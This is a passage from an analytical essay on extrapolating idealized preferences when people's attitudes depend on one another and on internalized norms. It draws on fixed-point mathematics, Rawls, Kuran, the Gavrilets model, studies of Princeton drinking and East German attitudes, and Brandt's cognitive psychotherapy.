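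Which information Salma should have depends on why other people's attitudes matter to her. To predict whether families will accept an educated bride, she needs their present attitudes, including their mistakes, because real families will make the choice. If she treats her neighbors' opinions as evidence about the custom, she should prefer the ones they would hold after reflection, which no longer rest on a medical error. If she wants to agree with others, the answer is less clear, because she may want to share the outlook of the people she lives with or of the people they would be at their best. Yudkowsky's appeal to the people we wish we were seems to favor the second, but Salma might reply that she did not choose her friends for what they would think after years of study.

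The advantage of using present attitudes is that they can all be listed before anyone begins to reflect, while the later ones can't be listed until the reflection is over. This difference hardly matters for the 45 neighbors, because they would drop the custom after learning one fact, whatever anyone else thought. It matters a great deal when several people are like Salma.

### Two sisters

Suppose Salma cares only about her sister Leila's opinion, and Leila cares only about Salma's. Each would reject the custom on reflection if the other would, and would otherwise accept it. To work out what Salma would think on reflection, the extrapolator has to know what Leila would think on reflection, which depends on what Salma would think.

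A fixed point is a set of attitudes, one for each person, that nobody would revise on learning all the others. The sisters have two fixed points, one in which both reject the custom and one in which both accept it. In either case, each sister learns that the other agrees with her, so she has no reason to change. Every fact about schooling and the sisters' characters is consistent with either outcome.

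There may also be no fixed point. Suppose Leila is a contrarian who would reject the custom only if Salma accepted it, while Salma still wants to agree with her. Whichever attitudes they hold, one of them will want to change. Yudkowsky calls a volition that contradicts itself a "muddle", as when a person would want a banana if he didn't get one and wouldn't want it if he did. The sisters are muddled as a pair, although each is clear about how she would respond to the other.

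The two sisters who want to agree have a different problem. An extrapolator who knew everything about them and could calculate without limit would still have two answers. This looks more like spread, the uncertainty that Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to measure, but his examples of spread are outcomes that depend on chance, unknown facts or calculations too hard to carry out.

### How much each person counts for the others

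Few people depend so completely on someone else's opinion. To allow for weaker influence, let an attitude be a number from −1, for complete acceptance of the custom, to 1, for complete rejection. Each sister's attitude after reflection is a personal pull plus a weight times the other's attitude. The pull is what she would think on reflection if the other were neutral. Salma has a pull of 0.4, Leila has a pull of 0, and each gives the other a weight of 0.5:

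Salma = 0.4 + 0.5 × Leila

Leila = 0 + 0.5 × Salma

Putting the second equation into the first gives Salma = 0.4 + 0.25 × Salma, so her attitude is 0.4 divided by 0.75, or about 0.53, and Leila's is about 0.27. No other pair of numbers satisfies both equations. Leila ends up mildly against the custom although she has no pull of her own. Salma ends up more firmly against it than her own pull would take her, because she influences Leila, who influences her in turn.

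For a larger group, let x be the list of everyone's attitudes, p the list of their pulls, and W the matrix (a table of numbers) that holds the weight each person gives to each of the others. A fixed point satisfies

x = p + Wx, or equivalently (I − W)x = p,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. There is exactly one solution, x = (I − W)⁻¹p, if the matrix I − W has an inverse. In words, there must be no pattern of attitudes, other than everyone being neutral, that could sustain itself by mutual influence alone if nobody had any pull. Two sisters with no pulls who gave each other a weight of 1 would fail this condition, because any attitude they happened to share would sustain itself.

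Under a stricter condition, people who keep revising in response to one another will reach the solution wherever they start. All the eigenvalues of W, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks certain patterns of attitudes, must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This holds if, for each person, the absolute values of the weights they give to others add up to less than 1. If influence is nonlinear, there is still a single fixed point when a change in other people's attitudes always moves a person by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the largest of those changes.

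The stricter condition fails when the sisters' attitudes depend strongly on each other. If each gives the other a weight of 2, the equations still have one solution, about −0.13 for Salma and −0.27 for Leila. Both then lean toward accepting the custom, though neither has a pull in that direction. If either moved slightly away from this solution, their responses to each other would carry them further from it. Attitudes on this scale can't go beyond −1 or 1, and applying those limits adds two more fixed points, one where both sisters completely accept the custom and one where both completely reject it.

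Even when there is only one fixed point, it may be hard to find. Suppose each person in a group of 100 gives each of the other 99 a weight of 0.01, so that the weights add up to 0.99. If everyone also has a barely noticeable pull of 0.01 toward rejection, everyone's attitude at the fixed point is 0.01 divided by 0.01, which is 1, or complete rejection. If each weight is 0.0096 instead, that attitude is only about 0.2. An extrapolator who misjudged the weights by 4 percent would therefore get the result wrong by a factor of five.

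### What an ideal observer knows about ideal observers

The philosopher Roderick Firth addressed a related circularity in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He analyzed the claim that an act is right as a claim about how any ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts and imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or partiality, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out ethical facts because the observer's reactions define rightness, so the definition would be circular if she already knew which acts are right.

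On Firth's analysis, the fact that an act is right is a fact about how ideal observers would react. If his restriction excludes this fact however one describes it, an ideal observer starts without knowing how she or any other ideal observer would react. One could restrict Salma's knowledge in the same way. She would then know everything about her neighbors except what they would think after reflection, and the circle would disappear.

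But she might work out what they would think. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) argues that ordinary people can, and often do, know how ideal observers would react. If they can, someone who reasons perfectly and knows every psychological fact about her neighbors could surely predict many of their conclusions. Preventing this would require limiting her psychological knowledge or her reasoning, both of which idealization is meant to improve.

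Firth's observers don't have this difficulty, because they have no special attachment to anyone. One of them could know exactly how another would react and still not want to match her. In the equations, all the weights would be 0, and each observer's attitude would equal her own pull. So the sisters' case is circular because they are attached to each other, not because they know about each other's reflection. Firth removes this attachment, but the argument for idealization needs it if disclosure is to change anyone's values.

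### Citizens who have heard one another's arguments

In *Political Liberalism*, an article replying to Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls (1995) considers a society in which everyone has finished reflecting on justice. Powell explains Rawls's terms in *Rawls, Democracy, and Ideology*. A person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her principles and her particular judgments until they fit each other. The equilibrium is wide if she has also weighed the leading alternatives and the reasons for them. It is general if all citizens have done this, affirm the same conception of justice, and recognize that they do.

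These citizens therefore know one another's views as they stand after reflection. If each would still affirm the conception knowing that all the others do, they are at a fixed point. The definition doesn't cover how a society would get there, or whether it could have settled just as firmly on another conception.

Powell asks whether general equilibrium could be a coincidence, with everyone reflecting alone and happening to agree. Some critics had read Rawls roughly this way. The political theorist John Dryzek complained that Rawls's method required only an isolated individual carrying out a thought experiment, the original position, in which parties choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Powell replies that real citizens have to judge the principles and the thought experiment together. He relies particularly on a footnote in which Rawls calls the equilibrium "fully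 inter-subjective", because each citizen has taken into account every other citizen's reasoning and arguments. On this reading, citizens move through discussion toward an agreement that Rawls places at "a point at infinity we can never reach".

The footnote alone doesn't require a conversation, since people can take account of an argument by reading it. Powell has better support in passages where Rawls describes citizens discussing how to set up the original position and whether to endorse its results. But these citizens exchange reasons. If Salma would respond only to her neighbors' arguments, the extrapolator could give her them all at the start, and she wouldn't need to know who finally accepted them. A circle would form only if people thought of new arguments while answering one another, and a perfect reasoner with enough time might think of those arguments herself. So Rawls's standard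 is easier to meet in isolation than one that has people respond to each other's attitudes as such, even though he describes it in more social terms.

Powell also doubts that agreement of this kind shows that a conception is just. The possibility of several fixed points gives him a further reason for doubt, because if a society could reach full agreement on either of two incompatible conceptions, the agreement can't by itself show which is more reasonable.

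### Present attitudes, or several rounds

The simplest answer is to tell people only about present attitudes. Suppose Salma now accepts the custom at −0.8 and Leila at −0.6, partly because both believe the story about infertility. The extrapolator corrects that mistake, so their pulls are 0.4 and 0 as before. It then tells each what the other thinks today. With a weight of 0.5, Salma moves to 0.1 and Leila to −0.4. This is still isolated extrapolation, because the extrapolator can deal with each sister separately, using facts available before either began. But Leila continues to accept the custom out of respect for an opinion Salma no longer holds.

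The extrapolator could then tell each sister the other's revised attitude, let both revise again, and repeat the process. The table shows the result if both revise at the same time.

| | Salma, weight 0.5 | Leila, weight 0.5 | Salma, weight 2 | Leila, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present attitude | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| After 1 round | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
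| After 3 rounds | 0.43 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.51 | 0.23 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| In the limit | 0.53 | 0.27 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With the smaller weight, the effect of the old mistake fades, and the sisters would approach the same result from any starting point. With the larger weight, they end in complete acceptance, even though neither still believes the story about infertility. If the extrapolator had started from their pulls of 0.4 and 0, the same procedure would have taken both to complete rejection. An error that reflection has already corrected can therefore still determine where people end up, and so can the order in which they revise.

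Each sister reflects alone with a list of facts in every round, but after the first round, her list includes what the other concluded from the previous list. The extrapolator is therefore tracing how the sisters influence each other. This is a limited form of joint extrapolation, in which nobody argues or sets an example. Solving the equations directly would avoid the rounds but would still require the weights, which describe that influence.

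A compromise would be to idealize everyone without any information about the others, and then tell them the results once. The second stage would need only the results of the first. The sisters would begin at 0.4 and 0, and with a weight of 0.5 they would finish at 0.4 and 0.2, not far from the fixed point. But for the sisters who simply want to agree, the first stage would produce no definite results, since neither would have a settled view until she knew the other's.

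### Only what holds at every fixed point

Another answer is to count an attitude among someone's idealized values only if she would hold it at every fixed point. In the village with 30 firm supporters of the custom, 30 firm opponents and 40 conformists, the 60 firm villagers hold the same attitudes at both fixed points, so the extrapolator can record those and leave the conformists' attitudes open.

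When people influence one another only toward agreement, the extrapolator can use two runs to learn which attitudes hold at every fixed point, without finding each one. In the first run, she supposes that everyone rejects the custom and lets people revise until nobody changes. The 30 firm supporters return to accepting it, and the other 70 stay against it. In the second, she supposes that everyone accepts it, and the same process ends with 70 people accepting it and 30 rejecting it. Anyone whose attitude is the same at the end of both runs has that attitude at every fixed point. If the two runs end in exactly the same place, there is only one fixed point. The extrapolator doesn't have to predict the order of a real cascade, but she does have to know how people respond to one another, so this isn't isolated extrapolation.

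This cautious answer fits what Yudkowsky says about humanity's unmade decisions. Where the course of humankind isn't predictable, he wants the system to leave options open and wait. If the uncertainty and contradiction become too great, an early system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Arbital likewise says that a system should ignore areas where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. It should stop a paperclip-making machine from destroying people, since nearly everyone would want it to, but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

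Leaving the custom alone matters more than leaving pizza toppings alone, because girls go on leaving school at 14 while the system waits. The custom continues by default, even though the villagers might have turned against it just as stably. Yudkowsky asks for less agreement before the system prevents something than before it steers people toward a particular future, but that distinction doesn't settle whether ending a custom counts as preventing a harm or as steering.

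Before giving up, the extrapolator might explain the circle to the people in it. Arbital suggests something similar for a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could ask what he would want after learning that his preferences are circular, and fall back on a simpler kind of help if his answer varied wildly depending on how this was explained. Salma and Leila could likewise learn that they might settle on either attitude, and say which they would rather share.

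If Salma and Leila would both prefer that they reject the custom together because of what it does to girls, each has a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on the other's attitude. The extrapolator had overlooked this reason, and including it might leave only one fixed point. But Salma might answer that she would prefer to share whichever attitude Leila would prefer to share. If Leila says the same, these preferences also depend on each other, and the extrapolator is no closer to knowing what either of them would value.

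## How far are private attitudes made by public norms?

In the calculations about Salma and Leila, each sister had a pull of her own, separate from the other's influence. A woman who grew up in the village may have acquired that pull from the custom itself, by watching older girls leave school at 14, hearing nobody object, and coming to think that leaving was right. People internalize a norm when they first follow it in public and later come to hold it privately. If most villagers have internalized the custom, an accurate count of private attitudes will show that most of them favor it, and announcing the count may strengthen the custom.

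The argument for idealization rests on the premise that an old norm survives because people misjudge one another. That premise is false wherever everyone has fully internalized the norm, because everyone then correctly believes that the others accept it.

### From the unthinkable to the unthought

Concealing an opinion may eventually affect what other people are able to think. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that people who misrepresent their beliefs under social pressure impoverish public discussion, which distorts private knowledge because people learn largely from what others say. A woman who pretends to approve of the custom can't keep mentioning what it did to her sister, so her neighbors stop hearing about that as well as her real opinion. Beliefs that people treat as unthinkable tend over time to become unthought, meaning that they no longer occur to anyone.

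Kuran describes two ways this happens. Within a generation, people base many of their judgments on social proof, which means they treat others' apparent belief in something as a reason to believe it. Across generations, people tend not to think about matters that earlier generations treated as settled. A grandmother in the village may know that educated women have children but keep quiet about it. Her daughter hears only that schooling causes infertility and believes it, and her granddaughter never wonders whether it's true.

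An anonymous poll could reveal the grandmother's doubts while she is alive, but a poll taken two generations later would show sincere approval. That later poll might not even include a question about infertility, since whoever wrote it would probably have grown up in the village too.

Kuran separates hard beliefs, which rest on direct observation, inference and analysis, from soft beliefs, which rest entirely on social proof. Learning what others really think will make a soft belief collapse only if the others don't hold it. Suppose that all 100 villagers believe the story about infertility because the other 99 seem to. If their attitudes are disclosed, each learns that the other 99 do believe it, which looks like confirmation. It would help them more to learn why the others believe it, which full information would include but a list of attitudes would not. Each would then discover that nobody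 has any evidence.

Internalization also helps to explain why some norms last. Outspoken people tend to weaken a norm that depends on preference falsification. Where they don't, according to Ross and Wang's account of Kuran's theory, it is because some people have come to hold a false preference by voicing it. They no longer have to choose between their reputation and their sincerity, and the norm no longer depends on pretense. This gives some reason to expect less hidden dissent behind a norm that has lasted for centuries than behind one that a government imposed ten years ago.

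### Actions, attitudes and beliefs about others

The mathematical model by Gavrilets and colleagues covers both possibilities, people who hide their attitudes and people whose attitudes change to fit what they do. Each person has an action x, which is 1 for publicly supporting a new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for staying silent. (In the equations about the sisters, x stood for attitudes.) Her private attitude, y, runs from −1, for complete attachment to the old norm, to 1, for complete attachment to the new one. The third quantity, ỹ, is what she believes the average attitude to be. She chooses the action that gives her the highest utility:

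u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

The first term is the benefit b of the new norm, which she gains by supporting it and loses by supporting the old one. The second is the cost c of taking either side. The third rewards her for acting on her own attitude, and the fourth for acting on what she thinks the others' attitude is. The numbers k₁ and k₂ measure how much she cares about each. If she stays silent, her utility is 0.

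Her choice depends on one score, b + k₁y + k₂ỹ. She supports the new norm if the score is above c, supports the old norm if it is below −c, and says nothing if it is in between. Gavrilets and his co-authors set both b and c to 0.2 in the simulations they illustrate. Suppose also that k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5 and the new norm is to keep girls in school. Everyone in the village believes the average attitude is −1, but the true average is 0.1.

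| | Attitude | Score before disclosure | Behavior before | Score after disclosure | Behavior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild opponent of the custom | 0.1 | −0.25 | Supports the custom | 0.30 | Opposes it |
| Firm opponent | 0.5 | −0.05 | Says nothing | 0.50 | Opposes it |
| Firm supporter | −1.0 | −0.80 | Supports the custom | −0.25 | Supports the custom |

The mild opponent falsifies her preference until she learns the true average. After disclosure, both opponents express their opposition openly, and the firm supporter's position does not change. So far, the model's results are consistent with the argument for idealization.

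But attitudes and beliefs also change after each round of actions. If x̄ is the average action of the people who took a side, the new values are

y′ = y + α₁(x − y) + β₁|x̄|(x̄ − y) + γ₁b

ỹ′ = ỹ + α₂(y − ỹ) + β₂(x̄ − ỹ) + γ₂b

The first rule describes how her own attitude changes. Its α₁ term represents cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's views, and moves her attitude toward whatever she has just done. The β₁ term moves it toward what she sees others doing. This influence is strongest when everyone who takes a side takes the same one, and disappears when they split evenly. The γ₁ term moves it toward the option that brings a benefit.

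The second rule is about her belief. Its α₂ term represents social projection, her tendency to assume that others think as she does. The β₂ term represents what she learns from watching them, and the γ₂ term represents any expectation she has that they will come to accept a beneficial option.

Internalization happens through the first rule. The mild opponent has an attitude of 0.1 but supports the custom in public. If α₁ is 0.05 and we ignore the other two terms, the first round closes 5 percent of the distance between 0.1 and −1, which takes her attitude to 0.045, and the second takes it just below zero. She now slightly approves of the custom, so she is no longer falsifying her preference. Seeing her neighbors support the custom would speed up this change, and the benefit of schooling would slow it down.

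### Accurate beliefs and no change

Gavrilets and his co-authors simulated populations of 10,000 people for 25,000 rounds. The average attitude at the start ranged from 0, meaning no overall preference, to −0.8, meaning people had deeply internalized the old norm. When the new norm brought a benefit, everyone adopted it if internalization was weak and the benefit large, and the two norms coexisted if internalization was intermediate. If internalization was strong or the benefit small, people rejected the new norm even though it would have made them better off.

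By the end of these runs, pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification had vanished, although some people might still say nothing if taking a side had drawbacks. Falsification can end because people start saying what they think, or because their private attitudes change to match what they have been saying. Even in the populations that kept the old norm, nobody was hiding their views or mistaken about other people's by the end.

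Suppose, then, that everyone in the village has an attitude of −0.9 and knows that everyone else does too. With the same settings as before, each villager's score is 0.2 − 0.45 − 0.45, or −0.70, far below the −0.2 at which she would stop supporting the custom. She would learn nothing new from disclosure. Even if she were falsely told that the others were neutral, her score would rise only to −0.25, and she would still support the custom.

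The old norm survives through conviction in loose cultures and through peer pressure in tight ones. By that stage, the peer pressure comes from attitudes that people really hold, so disclosing those attitudes may not relieve it.

Disclosure would correct more misperceptions earlier in the process. In the simulations, pluralistic ignorance rises to a peak and then falls, and it can arise even if nobody lies or keeps quiet. Someone who changes her mind without changing what she does gives her neighbors no sign of it. The first few people who also change what they do hardly affect average behavior, so beliefs about others lag behind attitudes. The peak comes sooner and is higher in loose cultures. Gavrilets and his co-authors think this might explain why the reanalyzed climate surveys from 55 countries showed more pluralistic ignorance in loose countries than in tight ones. The loose countries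 may have been surveyed near their peak. Testing this would require repeated surveys in the same countries.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, people learn about others only from what others do. It does not simulate polls, so the advice that publishing accurate polls helps in loose cultures is an inference from the lag. The simulations also begin with each person's belief about others matching that person's own attitude, so the average belief is correct at the start, whereas the argument for idealization is about groups that already contain a large hidden majority.

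A harmful norm's survival also depends on people having only two norms to choose between. In versions of the model where behavior can vary by degrees, the population always drifts to the option with the best material payoff. For example, a family could keep its daughter in school until 15 instead of 14. If each extra year only slightly reduced her chance of marrying, the village might gradually abandon the custom. But if most families refuse any bride who stayed past 14, one extra year hurts her chances as much as several would, and the two-option model fits better.

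None of the model's numbers come from a real society. Researchers have tested related equations in behavioral experiments, but the model's account of how tightness affects its settings rests on theory and mathematically simple formulas. The model also assumes that everyone observes the same average behavior. When Gavrilets and his co-authors gave people separate networks of contacts, some local pluralistic ignorance could last indefinitely. For example, a woman who sees only her cousins may stay wrong about what the village thinks, and disclosure would still give her new information.

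*Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) also models actions and opinions that shape each other, but under different assumptions. People see one another's actions through one network and share their opinions through another. Each person wants to act as her contacts do, to hold an opinion close to theirs and to her own earlier prejudice, and to act consistently with her opinion. If everyone gives these aims the same importance and all ties run both ways, actions stop changing after a finite number of steps and opinions gradually settle. A group can split permanently into two camps that support and take opposite actions, even though people share their opinions throughout.

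Aghbolagh and colleagues also report that their simulations qualitatively reproduce what psychologists found about drinking at Princeton in the 1990s. A model with several adjustable settings can often produce a familiar pattern, so this is a modest success, and the findings from the students themselves are better evidence than the simulations.

### One term at Princeton

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students in September and again in December how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. In September, the students thought they were less comfortable than the average student. By December, the men's own attitudes had moved toward what they wrongly supposed to be the norm, while the women's had not.

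If students kept moving their own attitudes toward the norm they perceive, their false belief about that norm would become true. Suppose that 100 students each rate their own comfort with drinking at 6 on a scale from 1 to 11 and the average student's at 8. If all of them move up to 8, their estimate of the average becomes correct. A poll would then accurately report an average of 8, and it would give nobody a reason to drink less.

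However, the study is small and covers only one term at one university. Prentice and Miller could not randomly assign students to believe in one norm or another. The men may have become more comfortable with drinking because they drank more and enjoyed it. Some may just have become more willing to give the answer they thought was normal.

Schroeder and Prentice's later experiment at Princeton doesn't settle the matter. On average, the first-year students' own comfort with drinking hardly changed, but that average combines men and women, so it could hide a rise among the men. Every student had also attended a discussion about alcohol, which may have prevented a change.

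### East Germans after 1990

Germany provides evidence about what happened to attitudes formed over decades when the public norm disappeared. Communist East Germany joined the Federal Republic in October 1990 and adopted its political and economic system. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large annual survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. They chose from five answers, ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces".

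Living under the East German state made people more favorable to state provision, even though its intrusiveness could have turned them against it. In 1997, people who had lived in the East before reunification were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to give the state all or most of the responsibility, depending on the question. The comparison allows for differences in age, education, work, family and income. By 1997 nobody needed to please the old regime, so these answers are unlikely to be left over from preference falsification.

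The gap was largest among older people. It ranged from 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, but only from 3 to 11 among those born after 1975, who had lived under communism only as children and young adolescents. Older West Germans, by contrast, were less favorable to the state than younger ones. Between 1997 and 2002, the overall gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that about two-thirds of this came from individuals changing their minds and one-third from younger people replacing older ones. At that pace, the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

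It has proved more persistent. The gap remained on all five questions when the survey repeated them in 2017. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, East Germans moved closer to West Germans on most questions between 1997 and 2002, with no clear movement after that. Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. West Germans had also become more favorable to the state, so the gap did not narrow only because East Germans were losing an old attitude. Using a different survey, however, Stefan Svallfors reported in 2010 that East Germans' views had quickly approached West Germans' by 2006, and that the two hardly differed among the young.

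Some people acquired the attitude without ever living under the regime. Among several hundred Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to favor state provision, although the difference was clear on only two of the five questions. Being born in the East did not itself make a detectable difference. Kuran expected attitudes to pass from one generation to the next because nobody discusses the alternatives, but these young people grew up in a country where people discussed them freely. Disclosure may not do much to change attitudes that people learn at home and still hold after years of hearing them challenged in public.

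The German evidence has weaknesses too. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2020 that East and West already differed before Germany was divided, and that certain kinds of people were more likely to leave the East. About 3 million had left by the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They were all born before then, so selective emigration might explain some of the larger gap among older people. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap due only to selection would not shrink among the same individuals over time, as this one did between 1997 and 2002. That is a good reply for the part of the gap that closed, but less convincing for the part that hardly moved afterwards.

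Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also estimate that about a quarter of the original gap reflects the money that poorer eastern states receive from the rest of Germany. Some of the rest may come from what happened after 1990, when many East Germans lost their jobs. Even if communism caused most of the gap, it may have done so in several ways. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention indoctrination and state control of schools and the press, but also people getting used to an all-encompassing state. Only some of these involve people coming to believe what they had to say in public.

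The comparison group is a problem too, because West Germans had also grown up under public norms and may have internalized them. The study measures the difference between two upbringings, so it doesn't show what a German would have thought of the state without either one.

### Who would still respond?

People often internalize public norms only partly. Most of the young men in the Riyadh hotel privately supported women's work, although few women had jobs where they grew up. The women at Princeton spent the same term on the same campus as the men and did not come to share the supposed norm. Disclosure can still work on people like these, whose private attitudes differ from what they see around them, and it seems to have worked in the Princeton discussions of pluralistic ignorance.

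A person can also internalize part of what a regime teaches and reject the rest. In 2018, about a fifth of the people from the East in the German survey reported that they had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 and had neither belonged to the ruling party nor worked in a sensitive public job. In 1997, these opponents had still been clearly more favorable to state provision than West Germans on four of the five questions. Learning how many others opposed the government might have helped bring them into the streets, but it would have given them no reason to change their minds about state provision.

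How well this reply works depends on how many dissenters remain when the information arrives. In the group of 100, 80 people privately rejected a norm, and each would speak if at least 30 did. Suppose that each year 5 percent of the remaining dissenters come to accept the norm, and nobody moves the other way. After 10 years about 48 dissenters are left, and an accurate poll would still lead all of them to speak. After 19 years about 30 are left, which is just enough. After 20 years fewer than 29 are left, and they would learn from the same poll that they are too few, so disclosure loses its effect within a year even though attitudes change gradually.

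Full information could still change the attitudes of some people who have come to accept the norm, because their attitudes, like Salma's, are conditional on what others think. But a survey of present attitudes, even a list experiment, can't distinguish them from people who would keep the norm whatever anyone else thought.

An experiment with newcomers to a group could test how far mistaken beliefs about peers change private attitudes, and whether the change outlasts the mistake. Researchers would ask new students about drinking before they arrive, tell a randomly chosen half what students privately think, and ask everyone again in the spring. Suppose that 70 percent of both halves object to heavy drinking at first, and that in the spring 66 percent of the informed students still object, compared with 50 percent of the others. Campus life would then account for a drop of 4 points regardless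 of what students knew about their peers, and the mistaken belief for a further 16. The researchers would next tell the uninformed students what their peers privately think and ask them a third time. If 58 percent then objected, half of the 16 points would have come from attitudes that still depended on the mistake, and half from attitudes that had outlasted it.

The researchers would need about 150 students in each half to detect a difference between 66 and 50 percent reliably. They would need more students to separate the two halves of the 16-point difference, and some would have to answer the third survey without hearing the figure, in case being asked again is enough to change the answers.

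This would be much harder to do for a norm that people learn in childhood, because babies are too young to be asked about girls leaving school at 14. Researchers could instead follow families who move from the village to a city where girls stay in school, and compare sisters who were 5, 10 and 15 when they left. If the older sisters still approved of the custom years later and the younger ones did not, that would suggest how long the custom takes to become a private attitude. But the sisters would also have started learning the city's norm about schooling at different ages.

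## Could idealization remove the influence of public norms?

A defender of the argument for idealization can accept that a custom shapes the private attitudes of people who live under it, and still expect those attitudes to fade under ideal conditions, because full information includes the history of a person's own attitudes. Huda, another woman in the village, left school at 14 and approves of the custom. If she were fully informed, she would know that she came to approve of it because her mother praised the girls who left and nobody she knew objected. If social pressure is all that supports her approval, the defender expects her to drop it once she understands this.

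Some facts about her past could well have that effect. Suppose Huda learns that she would have approved of any age the village had chosen, such as 12 or 16. Her approval is then no evidence that 14 is a good age. But someone can reasonably keep an attitude after learning that pressure produced it. Huda learned her sums from a teacher who hit children for wrong answers, and she still has no reason to doubt that 7 and 5 make 12, because she can check. Whether she would still approve of the custom depends on what else supports her approval.

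This defense changes the original argument, because Huda would be responding to facts about herself rather than to her neighbors' opinions. It could still support the conclusion if most villagers would turn against the custom after learning how they came to accept it. A majority would then oppose the custom after reflection, even though no majority opposes it today.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

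Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, which must come to mind at an appropriate time. He called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy and gave a detailed account of how facts might remove a desire. For Brandt, a desire is rational if and only if it would survive the procedure.

Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading because no therapist offers this treatment. Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. He excluded prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, since any of these could introduce someone's values into the procedure. Such a therapist could tell Huda how leaving school affects girls, but not that the custom is shameful.

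Brandt expected the procedure to work because he thought people acquire many desires by association and can unlearn them. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes three ways of unlearning a desire. A person can pair the desired thing with something unpleasant, stop pairing it with something pleasant, or keep reminding herself how it differs from similar things she has reason to like. Brandt relied mostly on the third, which also works for aversions. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him can keep recalling how that dog differed from his neighbor's.

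Piper lists four faults that Brandt thought could make a desire fade in this way:

- **False belief:** Someone wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be rich, then discovers that they care more about whether he is happy.
- **Culture or advertising:** Someone dislikes a low-prestige job that he has never tried and might enjoy.
- **Untypical examples:** The man fears every dog because of one bite.
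- **Early deprivation:** Someone pursues wealth because he was poor as a child.

Desires that come from culture matter most here, but Brandt's objection to them is narrower than the defender needs. He objects that the person has never experienced the thing he likes or dislikes. Huda knows what it is like to leave school at 14 but has no experience of staying, so Brandt's procedure would have her vividly imagine the extra years of school and what she might have done afterwards. That might change her mind by filling a gap in her experience, but the social origin of her approval would be incidental.

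The result of idealization also depends on which facts the person is given. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt as limiting them to the accepted science of the person's day, other factual claims that public evidence supports, and logic. If the best science available to Huda still held that schooling causes infertility, Brandt's procedure would reinforce her mistake. The argument for idealization avoids this problem because it assumes she is given the truth, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

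### Desires that facts do not move

Piper doubts that reflecting on the origins of a desire would usually remove it. A man who remembers his poor childhood may feel proud of how far he has come and want wealth even more. Or the desire may be so deep in his character that nothing can remove it.

Brandt saw that some desires might persist despite full information because people had learned them so firmly at an early age. "By my definition these qualify as rational," he wrote. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. A compulsive eater may fully understand the danger to his health, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If no fact weakens their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational. Piper traces the problem to Brandt's view that information is relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire. Medical evidence about liver damage would then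 be irrelevant to a drinker whose desire it doesn't change.

This difficulty is especially serious for public norms, because people learn many of them in childhood and hear them repeated for years. In the German survey, individual East Germans showed no clear movement toward West German views after 2002, despite hearing other views freely. The more thoroughly people have internalized a norm, the more likely it is to pass Brandt's test, so the test would remove only the weakly held norms.

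Sennett suggests a third category for desires that the facts would not affect, which are neither rational nor irrational. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, and those that the facts would create or strengthen are rational. An extrapolator could then decline to count Huda's approval if the facts didn't affect it. But the facts might not affect Huda's love for her children either, and leaving that out would be absurd, so the extrapolator would need some other way to tell the two apart.

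A stricter test risks removing too much. Brandt realized that if a desire were irrational whenever a person could conceivably weaken it by dwelling on how she acquired it, almost every learned desire would be irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper replies that this is no real distinction, since we still merely conceive of what would actually happen under hypothetical conditions. Brandt seems to be right here, because we can conceive of a marble dissolving in a glass of water, but it would not dissolve, and that is a fact about marble even if nobody tries it. Piper's better point is that until someone has gone through the procedure, it is hard to say which of her desires would fade. An extrapolator would therefore need a very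 good model of how Huda's desires respond to facts.

### Does a social origin discredit a preference?

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) begins with two people who want to bark at anyone wearing a necktie. A psychologist kidnapped Jack and conditioned him to feel this urge, which remained after he escaped. Jill lives where mourners wear ties and people customarily greet them by barking, and she wants to show respect. Both desires have outside causes, and Jill's comes from a public norm, but only Jack's seems foreign to him. Jill's desire fits with other things she cares about, such as comforting people who grieve.

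Adaptive preferences are desires that people form or change in response to what they can get. Jon Elster, who introduced the term, illustrated the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected that such changes happen without the person noticing. He contrasted them with deliberate efforts to shape one's own desires, as when someone who can't have fame sets out to care less about it. If Huda decided that school was worthless because her parents would never have let her stay, she resembles the fox.

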